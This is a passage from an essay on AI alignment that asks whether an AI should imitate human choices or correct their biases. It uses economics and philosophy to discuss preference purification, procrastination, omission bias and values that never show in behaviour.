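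Both researchers therefore allow that an imitator could learn without losing the protection of imitation, but only if it learns the way the person does. Developers don't yet know how to build such a system. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted AI developers would find a satisfying solution in 2026 to continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training. In July of that year, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observed that the field still largely treated continual learning as managing the text a model has in front of it. Byrnes thinks managing that text can't be enough.

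Even a copy that learned exactly as the person does might reach conclusions that the person would now reject. Wyeth and Demski start from the idea that people usually expect to benefit from more time to think, and that someone can become a better decision-maker without coming into conflict with their future self. One commenter on the plan disagreed, saying that after freeing themselves from years of state propaganda, they were at odds with the person they had been. Most people would call this change an improvement, but the earlier self might well have asked an AI to prevent it.

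## Is there a fact about which behaviours are values and which are biases?

The person who shook off years of propaganda would call their earlier self mistaken, and the earlier self would say the same of them. If one of them is right, there is a fact about what this person values, and an AI that only copies either self ignores it. If neither is right, there is no such fact for the copying AI to miss. But then a promise to build an AI that corrects people's mistakes has no fixed meaning, because different designers could make opposite corrections and none of them would be wrong.

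Economists have the same problem. They usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, but preferences can depend on details that hardly seem to matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students choosing between a coffee mug and some money typically valued the mug at $3.12, while students who already had the mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it back. The two prices seem unlikely to both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. An imitator would learn to use each price in its own setting, while a corrector would have to pick one.

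### Finding the preference behind the mistake

One response is to treat inconsistent choices as errors and work out what the person would have chosen without the errors. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) shows how a choice can reveal a mistaken belief. Suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads six times and can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on tails gives her a 45 per cent chance of winning $1, and a correct bet on heads gives her a 55 per cent chance. She bets on tails. If she likes money equally however the coin lands, she must think that tails is more likely, which is wrong because the coin is fair.

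Knowing her mistake helps reveal what she wants. Suppose after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and after six tails she asks for the reverse. Both times she asks for blueberries on the result she wrongly thinks is more likely, so she probably prefers them. An observer who assumed she just enjoys betting on a change would learn nothing about which berry she prefers.

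In this example, anyone can check the coin. When there is no outside fact to check, it is less clear what a mistake would be. In a footnote to *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin consider someone who chooses x when y is also available. They doubt that any data could show whether she would have been happier choosing y in that same situation. They think economists don't need to know this, because they can compare how well off she is when both options are available with how well off she would be if only y were.

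Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, don't look for true preferences at all. They define a person's welfare directly by what the person chooses:

x P\* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

This means x is unambiguously better than y for that person. When the person's choices conflict, Bernheim and Rangel do not rank the options. Someone who would pay up to $3.12 for a mug but would not sell it for less than $7.12 is better off with the mug than with $3, and better off with $8 than with the mug, but the mug and $5 are not ranked.

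Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake only when someone misunderstands the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. If these visitors choose differently when they notice the traffic, Bernheim and Rangel disregard the choice the visitors made without noticing it. An AI built on this principle would pull the pedestrian back but would not judge the price of the mug. It would correct far fewer choices than most people who hope to improve on human judgement have in mind.

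### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object that preference purification assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that a faulty psychological shell keeps the agent from acting on them. Psychologists can explain how a cafeteria's display affects what people eat, but they have no comparable explanation of how the inner agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

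Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect self-control, unlimited powers of reasoning and all the information anyone has ever published. If purification is to recover Joe's true preference, SuperReasoner has to make the same choice wherever the cake is. But he may know precisely how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and still find that nothing determines how to weigh health against enjoyment. He feels the same pull towards the front of the counter as Joe does, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. He could make up a fixed ranking to be consistent, but that wouldn't be a preference Joe had all along.

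This argument still allows for mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that a household has probably made one if it buys electricity from an expensive supplier when another sells exactly the same product for less. They also accept that a doctor may have to reconcile an unconscious patient's conflicting survey answers in order to choose a treatment. They compare this to a researcher who has to assign a single address to someone with two homes, without having discovered which home is the real one. An AI could smooth out people's inconsistencies in the same way, but its designer would be responsible for the result and couldn't claim to have found it in the person.

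Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful, but purification still has defenders. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that purification needs only structural rationality, so it doesn't require belief in a hidden reasoner. This answers the complaint about psychology well. It also fits what Nielsen and Rehbeck found in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), since the people who revised their choices had made mistakes by their own standards.

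But there is usually more than one way to make conflicting choices consistent. Leonard Savage, who broke his own principle when choosing between gambles, could have resolved the conflict by changing either choice. He decided which to change by imagining a simpler gamble and asking himself what he would choose. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it led him to the only correct answer.

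### Sensible shortcuts

Some supposed biases may not be errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that simple rules of thumb often work well in the settings where people use them, a view known as ecological rationality. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two foreign cities can reasonably guess that it is the larger, because large cities are in the news more often. Infante and colleagues cite his and Daniel Goldstein's complaint that psychologists treat such rules as "poor surrogates for optimal procedures".

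A separate school, resource rationality, explains apparent errors as the best use of limited time and computation. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of habits, which take less effort than planning. They suggest that an AI could use this principle to infer what people value, giving more weight to decisions that people had considered for longer. This is more flexible than a list of known biases, and they think it may avoid the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The principle rules out many strange planners, such as one that always picks the worst action. But it is itself a normative assumption, and it can't settle every case, because whether someone used their effort well depends on what they wanted.

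The household with the expensive electricity may have made a good decision, even though it looked like a clear mistake. If comparing suppliers takes three hours and saves £30, someone who values their free time at £15 an hour is right not to bother.

Even so, an AI acting for the household shouldn't copy this behaviour. The AI can compare the prices in a second, and the household would be glad of the £30. Paying too much was a reasonable response to a limit that the AI doesn't share, so it was neither something the household valued nor a mistake. Gigerenzer and the resource-rationality school may be right that people are more sensible than they look, but imitating people could still be a bad idea. A designer can improve on a shortcut without calling it irrational, provided that its only purpose was to save effort.

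### Are values preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right thing to look for. A preference ranks one option above another and leaves out the reasons. In their view, people construct preferences from values such as health, beauty and honesty, and sometimes these values don't produce a ranking. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. It may be that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, adding £100 to one of them should decide the matter, and it probably wouldn't.

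They model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as possible, and then acts. An advert might make the saver forget about the deposit on a flat, so that one standard drops out of the evaluation. That looks like a mistake. Or the saver might remember the deposit but care more about looking good while the advert is on the screen. This changes the weighing, and it is much harder to say that anything has gone wrong.

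Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good assistant might remind the saver about the deposit, then order the coat if the saver still wanted it. The assistant would not have to find the saver's true preference. But people would still have to agree on what a good assistant does for a saver who ignores the monthly reminder and regrets it each January.

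Armstrong thinks that people rely on shared normative assumptions to tell values from biases. He describes a simple agent that presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then presses another. Flipping the switch could be like coercive brain surgery, like releasing the agent from annoying social obligations, or like changing what it enjoys, and the agent's complete program fits all three descriptions. One commenter replied that biology could decide, because if the switch makes the agent less evolutionarily fit, it has done damage. But contraception reduces evolutionary fitness, and few people think that everyone who uses it is making a mistake.

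Another commenter went further and concluded that if nobody built the agent out of a planner and a reward function, no way of dividing it into those parts is true, though some are more useful than others. That may be correct about people too. It would matter little for the pedestrian, since practically everyone, including the pedestrian, agrees on what went wrong. Shared assumptions are enough to correct that kind of error, whether or not a deeper fact supports them, but they help less where people disagree.

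### Discounting the future

Alice, who puts off her paper until the ninth day, seems an easy case for correction. Economists often describe people like her with the formula

Uₜ = u(cₜ) + β × Σₖ δᵏ⁻ᵗ u(cₖ), adding up over all later times k

Here u(cₜ) is the value of what happens now. The factor δ reduces the value of later moments more the further away they are, and β reduces the value of everything that isn't happening now by the same proportion. Alice has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. Many economists treat β as the bias and δ as part of the person's values, so their corrector would set β to 1 and have her write the paper on the first day.

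The evening before the first day, Alice would rather write the paper on that day than on the ninth, because the first feels worth 10 (half of 20 points) and the ninth feels worth 6 (half of 12). The next morning she would rather wait, because writing at once feels worth 5 and writing on the ninth day still feels worth 6. Neither day is therefore unambiguously better by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion. The same is true of any other two days, since she always prefers the earlier one in advance and the later one when the earlier one arrives. The criterion implies only that writing the paper on any of the nine days is better than never writing it.

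Bernheim and Rangel give the case for each side. When people choose in advance, they are free of the temptations that make them lose self-control. But they may also think too abstractly, and appreciate a reward properly only when they are about to have it. As with the saver's moods, asking Alice which of her selves to trust doesn't settle this. Choosing in advance doesn't always make people wiser, either. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers picked a snack to eat a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier.

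The corrector also has to defend leaving δ alone. With a δ of 0.9 a year, a pleasure 20 years away counts for only 12 per cent as much as the same pleasure now. Someone who discounts this way is consistent, and most economists would call it a matter of taste. But the philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it irrational to care less about a part of your life just because it comes later. A corrector who agreed with him would change δ as well, and would take money from many contented people in their thirties and give it back to them in their seventies.

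Every morning, Alice plans to write the paper tomorrow. A more cautious way for an AI to help her would be to hold her to the plan she makes on the first morning, which would earn her 19 points instead of 12. The AI would still have to overrule her on the second morning, but it wouldn't need a theory of how much anyone ought to care about the future.

### Harmful acts and harmful omissions

Suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill 5 in 10,000. Some parents refuse the vaccine because they would feel responsible if it killed their child. Psychologists call this omission bias, which Cheung and colleagues measured in chatbots. Someone correcting this bias who counted only deaths would vaccinate every child and save 5 lives in 10,000.

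The parents would object, and so might anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die, including many moral philosophers. The law in most countries also treats killing much more severely than failing to save someone. If, as the corrector assumes, acts and omissions with the same results are equally bad, a surgeon who could secretly kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others would seem to have a good reason to do it. Some utilitarians would accept this in principle and look for practical reasons against it. Most other people would say that the corrector had removed one of their values.

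People who disagree about whether killing is worse than letting die could still agree about the vaccine. The vaccine halves the risk of death for the child who receives it, while the surgeon sacrifices one person for others. Someone who thinks killing is worse can therefore consistently say that parents who refuse the vaccine are making a mistake. A corrector that removed the distinction everywhere would go too far, and an imitator of the parents would leave children at greater risk.

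Whether the parents are inconsistent depends on how we describe their options. If the options are 5 deaths and 10 deaths, they chose the worse one. If the options are 5 deaths that parents caused and 10 that they failed to prevent, they may have chosen what they wanted. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature of an option stays the same when somebody else chooses. A car's colour does, but "a death I caused" becomes "a death the AI caused" once an AI makes the decision. On this test, who caused the death is a feature of the act of choosing and not of the outcome, so what the parents do themselves is an uncertain guide to what the AI should do for them. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

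One could also defend the parents' rule as a shortcut. People who are sure that a harmful act will do more good than harm are often wrong, so a strong reluctance to cause harm may prevent many disasters. An AI that predicts results much better might then have less need for the rule, just as it has less need to avoid comparing electricity prices. But someone who thinks that killing is wrong in itself would reject this comparison, because for them the rule isn't a shortcut and better predictions wouldn't make it unnecessary. Moral philosophers still disagree about this after long thought, so there is little reason to expect that more reflection would make everyone's copies agree.

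### Values that leave no trace

Behaviour fits too many accounts of what people value. Some values may also not affect behaviour at all, in which case even a perfect copy of human behaviour could leave them out.

Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who hates being worse off than her neighbours but never acts on it, because she would feel even worse about hurting them. She chooses exactly as she would if their success made her happy. They also consider someone who always shares when he can. He may enjoy sharing, or he may do it only to avoid guilt and wish that the opportunity had never come up. Even if he shares out of guilt, he may not avoid such opportunities, because avoiding them could make him feel guilty too. An imitator would share in either case, so a charity couldn't use it to find out whether asking him for money makes his life better or worse.

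A person can hide a desire even more thoroughly. A woman might long to sing but be so embarrassed that she never sings, never mentions the desire and denies it when asked. A copy of her behaviour would turn down singing lessons, as she would. That is good enough if the copy only has to act as she does. But an AI that consults the copy to find out what would be good for her won't learn that she wants to sing. A value learner that studied her behaviour would miss this too, so the example is no reason to prefer value learning to imitation.

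One reply is that a desire someone never acts on may be only professed, which is convincing when people gain something from what they say. A man who has every evening free and has talked for ten years about writing a novel may just like being thought of as a future novelist. If so, an AI that cleared his diary and bought him a desk would be taking him too literally. The reply doesn't apply to the singer, who gains nothing because she tells nobody.

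A different doubt about the singer example is whether anyone else has reason to believe in a desire that she never shows. Perhaps she would sing if she were drunk, or alone in a house where nobody could hear. A complete description of her policy includes what she would do in those situations, so it would then contain evidence of the desire. An imitator trained on ordinary records of her life would still miss the desire, but more data could in principle fix that.

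More data about choices wouldn't help with the envious neighbour, because she would choose the same way in every situation. Kőszegi and Rabin mention smiles, brain scans and happiness surveys as other kinds of evidence. These might reveal her envy, but someone would have to decide what they measure. Infante and colleagues warn that people's answers about life satisfaction depend on what they happen to be thinking about. If a survey asked her about her neighbours first, she might report more misery than she usually feels.
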